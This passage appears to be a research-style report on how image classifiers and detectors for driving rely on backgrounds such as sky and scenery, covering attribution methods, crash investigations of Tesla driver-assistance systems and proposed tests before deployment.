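The network trained on usual scenery made about 44 more errors when the scenery was shuffled. But the network trained on shuffled scenery, which could not have learned a link to the scenery, also made about 25 more, so some of the increase must come from the test images. The learned link accounts for only about 20 extra errors, or 0.04% of the images.

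The effect may be this small partly because the background carried little information. Knowing the setting can at best rule out about half of the 82 classes, and it doesn't help with signs that are common in both settings. The signs were also easy to recognise. The datasets contain no rain, snow or fog, and the researchers suggest adding such conditions to bring out larger differences. A background cue should matter most when the sign is hard to make out, so the result is weak evidence about distant or half-hidden signs. It also can't show the effect of the sky alone, because sky appears in both settings and the researchers did not vary it separately.

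### A low pixel ratio does not show a fault

Several things changed the pixel ratio more than the learned link did. Training networks on signs of a single shape, for example, raised it by 0.03 to 0.08. The researchers' explanation is that a network needs a sign's outline to tell a triangle from a circle, and the outline is only visible against its surroundings. A network trained on one shape needs the outline less. This is plausible, but these networks also had only 25 classes to distinguish instead of 82, so the easier task may explain part of the rise. Training on 25 classes of mixed shapes would separate the two explanations.

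The ratio also depends on the sign's shape. For ConvNeXt-Small trained on shuffled frontal scenery, the mean was 0.74 for rectangular signs, 0.67 for circular ones and 0.62 for triangular ones. If a heat map spread its attribution evenly, its pixel ratio would equal the share of the image that the sign covers. A rectangle fills its whole bounding box, a circle 79% of it and a triangle half, so these differences in area alone could produce this order.

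Motion blur had an even larger effect. The earlier paper tested one ResNet-18, trained on real signs, on artificial images with increasing blur. The same network's pixel ratio fell from 0.74 without blur to 0.63 and then 0.58. The network may have relied more on the background as the sign became harder to read. The blur may also have smeared the sign's colours beyond the outline used to compute the ratio.

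The toy classifier from the discussion of overinterpretation shows why a low ratio can be harmless. Its score was 3 for the sign, 3 for the sky and 1 for the pole. The Shapley values are the same, so the pixel ratio is 3/7, or 0.43. But the classifier recognises the sign with 95% confidence even when the sky is masked.

The pixel ratio can also be high when the background causes a failure, because it counts only positive attribution. Suppose the sign adds 3 to the score and a brick wall behind it subtracts 4. All the positive attribution falls on the sign, so the ratio is 1, even though the wall has made the classifier miss the sign.

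Sielemann and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their accuracy results. The ConvNeXt networks trained on usual scenery used the background more, as measured by Kernel SHAP, and were slightly more accurate on test images with the same scenery. Attention to the background therefore warrants investigation but doesn't prove that a network is defective.

### What a crop leaves in

The margin around a detected sign determines how much background the sign classifier receives. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) presents a pipeline for small in-car computers that expands each detected box by 20% on every side. The crop is then 1.4 times as wide and as high as the box, so 49% of it lies outside the box. Background makes up about 60% of the crop for a round sign and about three quarters for a triangular one.

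They widen the box so that the classifier's input includes the sign's immediate surroundings, its mounting and any part of the sign that the original box cut off. The wider box also makes the classifier less sensitive to small shifts in the box from frame to frame. Even a classifier that didn't use scenery would benefit from having a sign's whole rim in its input, so a wide margin isn't evidence that the classifier needs context. Their ablation study, which removes parts of the system to see what each contributes, covers only the steps that combine labels over time, so it does not show how much the margin helps.

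The system keeps the last five labels for each sign and locks one in if it appears at least three times with high enough average confidence. After that, a different label replaces it only if it has clearly higher confidence. In tests on night-time video from India, this raised accuracy from 64.8% to 75.3% because it filters out errors that last only a frame or two. But the scenery behind a sign changes slowly, so an error it causes could recur in several frames and become locked in. Mishra and colleagues did not test for this.

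### Heat maps for detectors

Heat maps for detectors have to explain a box's position as well as its class. Methods designed for classifiers mainly explain the class, as *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) presented D-RISE, which explains both. D-RISE extends the random-masking method for image classifiers from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018).

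D-RISE takes one detection, such as a box labelled "stop sign", and runs the detector on about 5,000 copies of the image, each with a different random half of it masked. In each copy, it looks for the candidate box most similar to the original detection, using this score:

similarity = overlap of the boxes × similarity of the class scores × objectness

Overlap means intersection over union, and objectness is the detector's estimate that the box contains any object. D-RISE leaves out objectness for detectors that don't output it. D-RISE then adds up all the masks, weighted by their similarity scores, so regions that tend to be visible when the detection persists get high values.

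Petsiuk and colleagues applied D-RISE to two detectors trained on COCO photographs and found that they often used regions outside the object's bounding box. A tap helped locate a sink, and ski poles helped detect skis. In one image, the heat map suggested that a detector had mistaken a television for a microwave because of what surrounded it. D-RISE can also explain a miss, because the tester can specify any box and class, including those of an object the detector didn't report. For one missed backpack, the map highlighted the straps, so the detector had found some relevant evidence.

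### Are the heat maps faithful?

A heat map is faithful if it shows what the model used. Some older methods produce convincing maps that hardly change when random numbers replace the network's weights. Petsiuk and colleagues tested D-RISE by randomizing the weights in this way, and its maps became unintelligible, as a faithful method's should.

They also planted a known cue by adding a coloured dot at a corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in COCO, then trained a detector on the altered images. On ordinary images without dots, its average precision was 12.7% lower for stop signs and 11.0% lower for hydrants, in relative terms, than that of a detector trained without the dots. When they placed a dot well away from a hydrant, the detector reported a hydrant in empty background, and the heat map highlighted the dot. D-RISE can therefore expose a background cue that a detector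 relies on, although a small, vivid dot in a fixed position is probably easier to expose than a large area of sky.

Several common measures of heat-map quality are less informative because they give higher scores to maps that highlight the object. The pointing game counts a hit when the map's highest value falls on the object. D-RISE scored 0.85 when tested against object outlines, compared with 0.52 for a simple gradient method and 0.42 for Grad-CAM. But as Petsiuk and colleagues point out, a faithful map of a model that relies on context should highlight the context, and the pointing game would count that as a miss. Agreement with human judgement has the same weakness. The survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) lists the greater consistency of RISE's smooth maps with human explanations as an advantage, but a tester who suspects that a model uses the sky needs to know where the model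 differs from people.

The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the output changes, without assuming where the evidence should be. A lower score is better, and D-RISE (0.044) barely beat the simple gradient method (0.046). The insertion test adds pixels to an empty image in the same order, and D-RISE led more clearly, with 0.56 against 0.46. Both tests have the problem that they run the model on partly masked images, which are unlike its training data.

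Random masking can also credit irrelevant regions because they are visible at the same time as relevant ones, a weakness that *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) calls saliency misattribution. If a detector gives a traffic light a score of 0.9 when the lamps are visible and 0.1 when they are masked, the sky has no effect on the score. But if each region is visible in half the masks, the average score is 0.9 over the masks that show the lamps and 0.5 over those that show a given patch of sky, so the patch gets more than half as much credit as the lamps. Since sky can cover far more of the image than the lamps do, a pixel ratio computed from this raw map would wrongly suggest that the detector relied mostly on the sky. Subtracting the average score over all masks, also 0.5, would remove this error, though some random noise would remain with a limited number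 of masks.

### Does CLIP associate roads with street signs?

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) offers some evidence about road scenes from tests of CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions. The researchers took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used a generative AI image editor to place every object in 20 new settings. CLIP then labelled each picture from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its most frequent labels for pictures with a road background included "zebra", "trailer truck" and "street sign". For pictures with railway tracks, they were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car".

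Agarwal and colleagues interpret these answers as a sign that CLIP associates backgrounds with objects. That seems right for railway tracks, because bullet trains and freight cars were not among the 33 objects. The evidence for roads is weaker. Zebras, trailer trucks and street signs were among the objects, so some of those answers must have been correct. The researchers list the most frequent answers without counts, so readers can't tell how often CLIP answered "street sign" when the image contained none.

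Their other results raise doubt about whether heat maps reveal reliance on the background. Changing the background lowered one CLIP model's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, to 52%, so about half of its errors on the edited pictures were new. The researchers then sorted the errors by cause using their own heat-map method. They counted an error as background-driven if the map highlighted mainly the background, and only 15.6% of the errors met that criterion.

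The editor may have accidentally altered some of the objects, which would explain part of the gap. But the new background may also have changed the answer while the heat map stayed on the object, for example by making a chimpanzee look more like a related ape. A heat map shows where the evidence lies, so it can miss this influence. Comparing the outputs before and after the background change would reveal it.

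When the researchers shrank the objects within the picture, the share of background-driven errors for the same model rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. This fits the expectation that background matters more for distant signs, although the pictures showed mostly animals and household objects.

### Traffic lights and the sky

Traffic lights often appear against the sky, so they are the obvious place to look for the pattern that Carter and colleagues found in an ImageNet classifier. However, there seem to be almost no published tests of whether traffic-light detectors depend on the sky. The study by Agarwal and colleagues gives one indirect hint against a strong link between sky and traffic lights. CLIP could choose the label "traffic light", but for pictures with a sky background it most often answered "vulture" and "airship". Those pictures always contained some other object, though, and CLIP is not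 a traffic-light detector.

In *VATLD*, a study from the car-parts maker Bosch, Gou, Zou and colleagues (2020) examined a traffic-light detector's errors on a public set of 8,334 test images. They trained a second network to describe each cropped light with 32 numbers, which captured properties such as colour, brightness and the background within the crop. They then changed these numbers slightly to generate an altered light, put it back into the original scene and ran the detector again. Of the 7,286 training lights the detector had originally found, 6,830 fell below the detection cutoff after changes within a set limit.

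Darkness and ambiguous colour best explained these weaknesses. On the test images, the detector also gave low scores to very bright red lights, which were rare in its training data, and to some yellow lights. Its uncertain false detections included pedestrian signs and the rear lights of cars. None of these results suggests that the detector relied on the sky, but the method could hardly have found such a dependence because it changed only the crop. The researchers left the context of the driving scene for future work.

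They justified this by saying that most detectors use only local features. The D-RISE results from the same year cast doubt on that assumption, because the detectors used taps and ski poles outside the bounding box. Darkness and background may also be hard to separate. Gou and colleagues report that some lights were dark because they stood in the shadow of a building or tree, and these lights may often have had that building or tree behind them instead of open sky.

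Other studies of traffic lights had different aims. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) trained a classifier to decide whether a whole daytime street image contained a green light, and used it to compare attribution methods. The classifier was right about 95% of the time, but its training labels did not mark where the light was, so it could use any clue in the scene, such as whether the cars ahead were braking. *Improving Performance of the PRYSTINE Traffic Sign Classification* (2021) used masking on a classifier for signs and lights to find parts of the network that could be removed to save computation.

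D-RISE could in principle fill the gap, but its usual settings are too coarse for small lights. It builds its masks on a 16 × 16 grid, so on a 1280 × 960 pixel street image each cell is 80 pixels wide and 60 high, and a distant light shares a cell with the sky around it. Petsiuk and colleagues also used a 30 × 30 grid, but its cells are still about 43 by 32 pixels, and it needs more masks. Even with 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image on the faster of their two detectors. At that rate, processing Bosch's test images would take almost a week on a single graphics processor of the type they used.

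Evidence about detectors in actual vehicles is even harder to get. Bosch's engineers also used VATLD to analyse detectors in production, but Gou and colleagues published results only for the public data because the rest was confidential.

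## When does background dependence become a hazard on the road?

A wrong output in a single camera frame rarely changes what a car does. The error becomes a hazard only if it persists across frames, no other sensor or map corrects it, it changes the car's speed or path, and any driver doesn't step in. Each condition keeps some errors caused by the background from becoming hazards, but several involve systems that, like the detector, rely on the background.

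How long a detection error must last to become dangerous depends on the car's speed. A car travelling at 74 miles per hour (33 metres per second) that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 78 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 2.4 seconds. If an obstacle comes into view seven seconds ahead, the system has about 4.6 seconds to detect it in time for the car to stop, so missing it for the first two seconds does no harm. Many misses should end as the object grows in the image, but those that last longer than 4.6 seconds are dangerous.

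### Why averages over frames mislead

Suppose a detector misses an object in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.1^10, or 1 in 10 billion.

But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a background that causes a miss in one frame will probably cause another in the next. Suppose that 1% of encounters have a background that raises the miss rate to 90% per frame. To keep the overall average at 10%, the rate in the other 99% of encounters has to be 9.2%. The probability of ten misses in a row is then:

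0.01 × 0.9^10 + 0.99 × 0.092^10 ≈ 0.0035

That is about 0.35%, or 1 encounter in 290, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. The average miss rate is the same as before, but the long failure is about 35 million times as likely. The 1% and the 90% are illustrative, not measured. The result also depends on how constant the failure is:

| Miss rate per frame in the hard 1% of encounters | Ten misses in a row | Fifty misses in a row |
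|---|---|---|
| 10% (the same as everywhere else) | 1 in 10 billion | Practically zero |
| 90% | 0.35% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 0.90% | 0.61% |

At ten frames per second, fifty frames last five seconds, which is longer than the 4.6 seconds in the braking example.

Lowering the average miss rate can leave this risk unchanged. If a developer cut the miss rate on ordinary backgrounds from 9.2% to 4%, the average over all frames would fall from 10% to about 4.9%, but the probability of ten misses in a row would still be 0.35%. The risk is also unevenly spread, because bridges and buildings don't move. A commuter whose route includes a bad background is exposed to the risk every day, as is anyone else who drives that route in a car with the same software.

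### What tracking can repair

Once a tracker has picked up an object, it can predict the object's position through a few missed frames, so a background that makes the detector miss the object briefly does little harm. But the tracker can't follow an object that the detector has never reported.

Many systems also require several detections before they act. Suppose a tracker accepts an object that appears in at least three of five frames. If the detector misses a real object in 10% of frames, independently, the tracker will reject it 0.9% of the time. If the detector misses it in 90% of frames, the tracker will reject it 99.1% of the time. Voting thus reduces errors, both missed objects and phantom ones, where the detector is usually right and increases them where it is usually wrong.

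Tracking improved the precision of Lazar and colleagues' sign detector much more than its recall, as one would expect if the detector kept missing most of the same signs from frame to frame. Signs that were too small or too well hidden would give the same result.

### When radar, lidar and maps help

Radar and lidar don't rely on visible colour, so the sky behind an obstacle hardly affects them. This makes them a good safeguard when a camera misses a lorry because of its surroundings. But they can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so they offer little protection when the background changes the camera's reading of the light.

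The value of additional sensors depends partly on how the designer combines them with the camera. Suppose the camera misses an obstacle in 0.35% of encounters and the radar, independently, in 1%. A car that brakes when either sensor reports the obstacle will fail to brake in about 1 encounter in 29,000. A car that brakes only when both report it will fail in 1.35% of encounters, which is worse than the camera alone. Designers may still prefer the second rule because it reduces false alarms. If each sensor independently reported a nonexistent obstacle in 1% of encounters, both would do so together in only 0.01%.

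The automatic braking of the 2015 Tesla Model S followed the second rule. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), an investigation report by the US road-safety regulator, the camera and the radar had to agree before the car would brake by itself. In such a car, the radar can keep the car from braking for an object that the camera falsely detects, but it can't make the car brake for one that the camera misses.

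A map can help with traffic lights, where radar can't. If the map shows no junction within a kilometre, a reported red light is probably false. If it shows a light that the camera hasn't found, the car can slow down and prepare to stop. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* instructions for the Model Y describe a feature that uses GPS data and the forward cameras, and slows the car for every light it detects, including green ones. This makes a misread colour less dangerous, but it doesn't help when both the camera and the location data miss a light. Maps are least reliable at temporary lights and new roadworks. They can also contain the detector's errors if a developer builds them from detections by cars on the road, since every car that passes a misleading billboard may report the same false sign.

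### The driver as the last barrier

An attentive driver is a strong safeguard against background reliance, since the background rarely makes people overlook a large, clearly visible vehicle. Low contrast can hide an object from both the driver and the camera, but inattention is the greater problem in practice. The US National Transportation Safety Board notes in its 2020 report, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, that people are poor at monitoring automation.

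The crash in that report happened before the car was due to remind the driver to hold the wheel. The driver had switched on Tesla's automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At 69 miles per hour, the car would have shown its first reminder after about 25 seconds without hands on the wheel. A driverless car has no driver to warn, so its sensors, maps and planner have to catch the error.

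### The pale trailer in Florida

Three faults can look alike in accounts of real incidents. With low contrast, an object's colour and brightness are so close to those of its surroundings that its outline disappears. With a look-alike, the system mistakes something similar for the target, such as a round yellow moon for a yellow traffic light. With background reliance in the strict sense, the surroundings change the output even though the object is clearly visible, or produce a detection on their own.

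The incident closest to the sky examples from the overinterpretation study happened near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove under a semitrailer crossing the highway, killing its driver. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade publication, quoted Tesla's explanation that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor-trailer against a brightly lit sky".

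That explanation describes low contrast, which the conditions neither confirm nor rule out. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the weather was clear, the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem, so the camera is unlikely to have been dazzled. But the sun must have lit the side of the trailer facing the car, and a sunlit white surface can be nearly as bright as the sky.

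The regulator's explanation concerns what the sensors were designed to detect, not the sky. NHTSA found that the camera's processing chip classified vehicles by comparing them with a large set of images of vehicles' rear ends, so the side of a trailer was not a "true" target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the lorry was crossing its path. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to a mock vehicle that crossed in front of it. NHTSA also asked a dozen manufacturers, and none said that its automatic braking up to model year 2016 was meant for crossing traffic. Two sensors that work on different physical principles can both fail in the same situation if they were designed for the same limited task.

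The lack of side views in the classifier's data can't be the whole explanation. With cruise control on, as it was in Williston, the car could also brake for an object that the camera detected but could not classify, provided the radar detected it too. So either the camera did not detect the trailer as an object, or the radar did not detect it. The first possibility is consistent with Tesla's explanation, but nobody can check it, because the only camera images investigators recovered came from an unrelated earlier event. The NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck", but did not establish a cause at the level of pixels.

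The failure lasted for the whole approach. NHTSA estimated that the lorry should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. The driver took no action in the last 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, and the car had detected hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes on Autopilot. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation.

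### A second trailer, before sunrise

A very similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 gives reason to doubt that a bright sky was essential. A Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a crossing semitrailer at 6:17 a.m., 27 minutes before sunrise. The trailer had side lamps and reflective tape along its lower edge. Tesla told the NTSB that the vision system had not consistently detected and tracked the lorry, and that its detections had never matched the radar's.

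"Not consistently" suggests that the camera detected the lorry in some frames but not in enough of them, a failure that voting over several frames makes worse. Both crashes involved the side view of a crossing trailer, but the sky was different. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sky, because the cars were different models and darkness can also reduce contrast.

This time, Tesla supplied about six seconds of video, which NTSB used to estimate the lorry's speed. NTSB did not report which pixels the vision system used or what the system would have detected against another background. It attributed the lack of braking to the system's design limitations.

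The gap under the trailer could also have mattered. The trailer's lower edge was 3.6 feet (1.1 metres) above the road, so its long middle section did not touch the ground. If the Tesla's software needed a visible edge where an object meets the road, as van Dijk and de Croon's depth network did, it would have had trouble with the side of any high trailer. This is conjecture because neither investigation examined it.

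Using map data to restrict where Autopilot could run could have prevented both crashes without a better detector. Tesla stated in its manual that Autopilot was meant for roads without cross traffic, but 34 side roads and driveways joined the five-mile stretch around the Delray Beach crash. The NTSB points out that such systems can already identify the type of road they are on. Tesla's software did not use this information to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. In Williston, it had classed the highway as a "preferred" road and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 miles per hour.

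### Moons, billboards and a lorry full of traffic lights

Evidence about traffic lights and signs is thinner, because it comes from owners' videos. In July 2021, a Tesla owner filmed the car's display repeatedly showing a low, yellow moon as a yellow traffic light. AI Incident Database's *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light* treats the claim that the car kept slowing down as an allegation, and SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light* notes that the speed on the screen doesn't appear to change.

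The moon looked like a yellow traffic light, and a camera can't easily judge the distance of a small bright spot. The dark sky around it may also have contributed to the error, if the training images often showed lit signals against such a sky. Testing this would require putting the same disc in front of a wall or a hillside and checking whether the software still reported a light. None of the accounts mentions such a test.

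Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) describes several other videos. One car began to slow for a Burger King sign, apparently mistaking it for a stop sign, and then carried on. Tesla fixed that error in a later update. Another owner noticed that his car always came to a full stop at the same place in the middle of a road, where a billboard showed a picture of a stop sign. A fixed scene produces this kind of repeated error, which would be negligible when averaged over all the frames of a year's driving.

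The billboard error is close to the opposite of background reliance. The software correctly recognised the pattern of a stop sign but didn't use the surroundings, which showed that the sign was part of an advertisement. Another Tesla made the same kind of error with a lorry that was carrying traffic lights. Training a detector to ignore everything outside the object could make such errors more common, unless a later step checks whether a sign or light applies to the car. A map could help with the billboard by showing that there is no junction there.

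### Braking with nothing ahead

Starting in late 2021, many Tesla owners complained that their cars slowed sharply on open roads with adaptive cruise control on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed a four-year investigation of about 695,000 cars, counts about 25,900 incidents. In a typical incident, the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, and the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. NHTSA identified no collisions.

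The distance to the car behind may explain why the braking was rarely dangerous. A car that loses 15 miles per hour in two seconds slows at about 3.4 metres per second squared. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by about 4 metres in that time. This loss matters little if the gap was 60 metres but a great deal if it was 10, because the driver behind still has to brake to match the lower speed.

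Many complaints mentioned sunny conditions and shadows on the road. A shadow could cause false braking in two ways. The network might mistake it for a dark object, which would make the shadow a look-alike. Or the network might have learned that a dark patch on the road usually means a car above it, which would be true background reliance. Van Dijk and de Croon's depth network detected some objects only when they had a shadow, which gives the second explanation some support. But sun and shadows are common on any highway, and NHTSA does not report how often cars drove through them without braking, or identify what in the images caused the braking.

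The data offer weak evidence that radar acted as a barrier to phantom detections. NHTSA reports that some of the pattern in Tesla's data aligned with the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Removing a sensor that had to confirm the camera's detections would probably let more phantom detections through. However, complaints also rose with media coverage, and Tesla changed the software in early 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, so better software may have partly replaced radar in filtering out phantom detections.

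### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

The most serious recent evidence is NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, of Teslas using Full Self-Driving, a system that relies only on cameras. Conditions such as glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the camera images. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the degradation or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. In further crashes found during the investigation, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

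These are cases of low contrast or lost detail, and NHTSA's findings contain no evidence of reliance on the background. Poor visibility could still make such reliance more dangerous, because a vision system will probably depend more on context when an object is harder to see. A driver who follows another car into low sun may be depending on a system that detects that car mostly from the road and lane markings.

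Tesla has since updated the software that detects degraded camera images, and concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis and asked Tesla for further evidence on how well the system detects poor visibility and alerts the driver. Even a perfect detector of glare and fog would not protect against background reliance, because an image of a traffic light in front of an unfamiliar wall can be sharp.

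## What should an evaluation test before deployment?

An evaluation before deployment should test whether the system still finds an object when the background changes, whether it reports an object when only the background is there, and whether either error would last long enough to cause harm. No published procedure seems to cover all three for driving. Researchers have published most of the steps, though often only for general photographs. The rest are inferences from the evidence on driving data.

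### Two measurements from 2020

*Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) tested 32 networks on 31,801 ImageNet photographs and distinguished two properties. Background invariance means that a network's accuracy stays the same when the background changes. Background influence is how well the network can predict the label from the background when the object is masked.

Researchers measured the background's influence by covering each object with a white patch. ResNet-18 still gave the missing object's label in 0.89% of the images, and a much larger and more accurate network did so in 5.88%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give the right label 0.1% of the time. To measure invariance, or how well accuracy holds up when the background changes, they kept the object and replaced everything else. On a smaller photo collection, VOC12, accuracy fell from 95% to 75%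 with white backgrounds and to 46% with textured ones.

*Noise or Signal* found that more accurate networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but lost less accuracy when the background changed. A team that measured only one of these properties could therefore misjudge a model. For a detector, the main risk of relying on the background alone is reporting objects that aren't there, while the main risk of sensitivity to background changes is missing real ones.

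Sehwag and colleagues excluded images in which the object covered less than 5% of the area, because masking such a small object hardly changed most networks' predictions. A test for autonomous vehicles can't use that filter, because it would exclude distant signs. A sign of 10 by 10 pixels covers less than 0.01% of a 1280 × 960 image.

*Noise or Signal* added a control for the effects of editing the images. It compares a model's accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from other images of the same class with its accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. Both sets have cut edges, so the difference in accuracy, called the BG-gap, is closer to the effect of the background's content. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% on same-class backgrounds and 76.3% on random ones. A tester who compared only the originals with the random backgrounds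 would report a loss of 19.9 points, but the BG-gap is 6.0 points. The other 13.9 points come from the cutting and pasting, or from mismatches in light, scale and layout.

### Listing the backgrounds

The team should start by listing what can appear behind each type of object in the ODD. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) warn in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that nobody can specify an ODD down to individual pixels, so the list has to consist of things that people can name. Sielemann and colleagues sorted the panoramas they used for their artificial signs by time of day, weather, contrast and type of light, and these categories offer a starting point. The longer list below is inferred from the evidence on skies, roads and street scenes.

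| Property | Values to cover |
|---|---|
| Sky | Clear, broken cloud, overcast, low sun, dusk, night |
| Horizon | Object above it, across it or below it |
| Tree cover | None, bare, in leaf |
| Building fronts | None, pale, dark, brick, glass |
| Season | Spring, summer, autumn, winter with snow |
| Region | Each region in the ODD, here five |

These values give 5,400 combinations, some of them impossible. Software testers often test only enough combinations to cover every pair of values at least once, which would take at least 30 scenes here (six skies times five building fronts). Abrecht and colleagues also recommend recording real roads under varied conditions, so that details nobody thought to list get into the data by chance.

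An object's background can change as the vehicle approaches it. Suppose a traffic light hangs 5 metres above a flat road, the camera is at 1.5 metres, and a 10-metre building stands 50 metres behind the light. The camera sees the light against the building from more than 35 metres away, and against the sky once it is closer. A test that used only nearby lights would never show this light against the building.

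The team also needs a list of rare pairings of object and setting. It can count how often each class appears with each background in the training data and use a measure such as NPMI to pick the pairs that are rare or missing. It also needs to consider severity because, as Abrecht and colleagues note, a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a common one with mild consequences. A person on a motorway belongs on the list even if no training image shows one.

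### Seven tests

No single test covers both missed and phantom objects and also identifies the cause.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the object, swap the background | Missed or misread objects | Failures that need a realistic scene | Published, mostly on general photographs |
| Remove the object, keep the background | Phantom objects | Missed objects | Published, mostly for classifiers |
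| Show background alone, unedited | Phantom objects | Missed objects | Published for classifiers; inferred for detectors on the road |
| Suppress one region at a time | Which region matters | Regions that can replace each other | Published for vehicles; inferred for traffic lights |
| Use unedited images of rare pairings | Failures in real scenes | The cause of a failure | Published on general photographs |
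| Hold out whole locations | Reliance on memorised places | Which pixels the model used | Published on driving data |
| Find minimal subsets | Unexpected cues that are sufficient | Whether the model needs them | Suggested by MIT EECS |

**Swapping the background.** The team cuts out an object, places it on backgrounds from the ODD list and checks whether the detector still reports the right class in the right place. The correct class and box stay the same after the swap, so nobody has to label the new images. This is a form of metamorphic testing, in which engineers change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then check for that effect. *TigAug* (2025) tests traffic-light detectors this way, including by changing the colour tone of the lights.

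Each object should appear on several backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal*, 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made a classifier answer with the background's class, and a single insect background did this to as many as 52% of the other objects. Sehwag and colleagues recommend that future work measure performance on the worst background instead of a random one. A team that does this should fix the number of backgrounds in advance, because testing more backgrounds finds more failures. If each background independently causes a miss 2% of the time, 64% of objects will fail on at least one of 50 backgrounds.

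An imprecise outline can spoil the test by carrying some of the old background along with the object. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which swaps backgrounds to create training images, uses one threshold for the object mask and another for the background mask. The object mask is tight to exclude scenery, and the background mask leaves out every patch that might contain part of the object.

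**Removing the object.** The team erases the object, fills the gap and checks whether the detector still reports something there. *Noise or Signal* filled the object's bounding box with strips of scenery from the same image. It avoided learned inpainting because an inpainting program might, for example, fill a gap in a flower with an insect. In a street scene, the program might put a car back into a parking bay, and the detector would be right to report it.

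Filling an erased road sign along its outline is risky, because an octagonal patch still looks like a stop sign. For traffic lights, the team should repeat the test with the pole left in and with it removed. If the system keeps detecting the erased light until the pole is also removed, the sky alone was not enough to produce the detection. These precautions are inferences from how the test works.

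The evaluation should test the vision system on backgrounds alone, using unedited scenes that never contained the object, because erasing an object can leave traces such as a shadow or a reflection. For traffic lights, the team could use junctions without signals, railway bridges and open sky above straight roads. It should record the number of false reports and the highest "traffic light" score in each scene, since many scores just below the cutoff would be an early warning.

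The team should mask the sky while leaving the traffic light visible, a reverse test that the overinterpretation study did not report. It should mask sky, road, buildings and trees separately, because a combined "background" mask can't show which of them matters. It should also mask regions in pairs, because if either the sky or the pole is enough to support a detection, masking only one of them will show no effect.

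The choice of fill used to replace the background can change the result. When Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced entire backgrounds with artificial ones, missed objects rose by an average of 13% across five detectors with a plain colour, 20% with a smooth gradient and 32% with blurry noise. If a detector appears to depend on the background with only one type of fill, the fill itself is probably causing the effect.

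The team can search its driving logs for real images of objects against backgrounds they rarely appear against, such as a traffic light in front of a dark wall. These images need no editing, but they may be difficult for reasons other than the background. The team should therefore compare each one with an image from an ordinary setting that shows the same class of object at a similar size, brightness and degree of occlusion. Even then, a difference in detection doesn't prove that the background caused it.

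**Held-out locations.** A random split of driving data often puts the same street in both the training and test sets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured this overlap in two public datasets used to train models that map the road around the car. In nuScenes, more than 80% of the validation and test samples were within 5 metres of a training sample, and in Argoverse 2 more than 40% were. On splits with no shared locations, some models lost more than 45 points of mean average precision.

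Planners can also score higher at places they saw in training. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in the NAVSIM benchmark lay within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each planner once on the standard split and once on a split by location, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The three planners that used sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when trained on the split by location, and one without sensors scored 1.5 points lower. For the planner with the largest drop, the standard version led by 6.9 points at places its training drives had passed and by 0.7 points elsewhere.

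The comparison must test both versions on the same scenes. When Poh and colleagues scored each version on its own test set, as a benchmark would, the planners with sensors appeared to lose only 0.3 to 2.1 points, because the two test sets differed in their mix of cities and scenes. The test method also matters. An earlier study removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop on a benchmark that includes artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues did the same with two planners and found a drop of about 11 points on recorded Pittsburgh scenes.

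*Localization Is All You Evaluate* recommends two kinds of split, one that holds out neighbourhoods within the training cities and one that holds out whole cities. In a new neighbourhood, the buildings behind a traffic light are different but may have the same style. A new city also changes the style, road markings and signs, which makes a drop in performance harder to explain.

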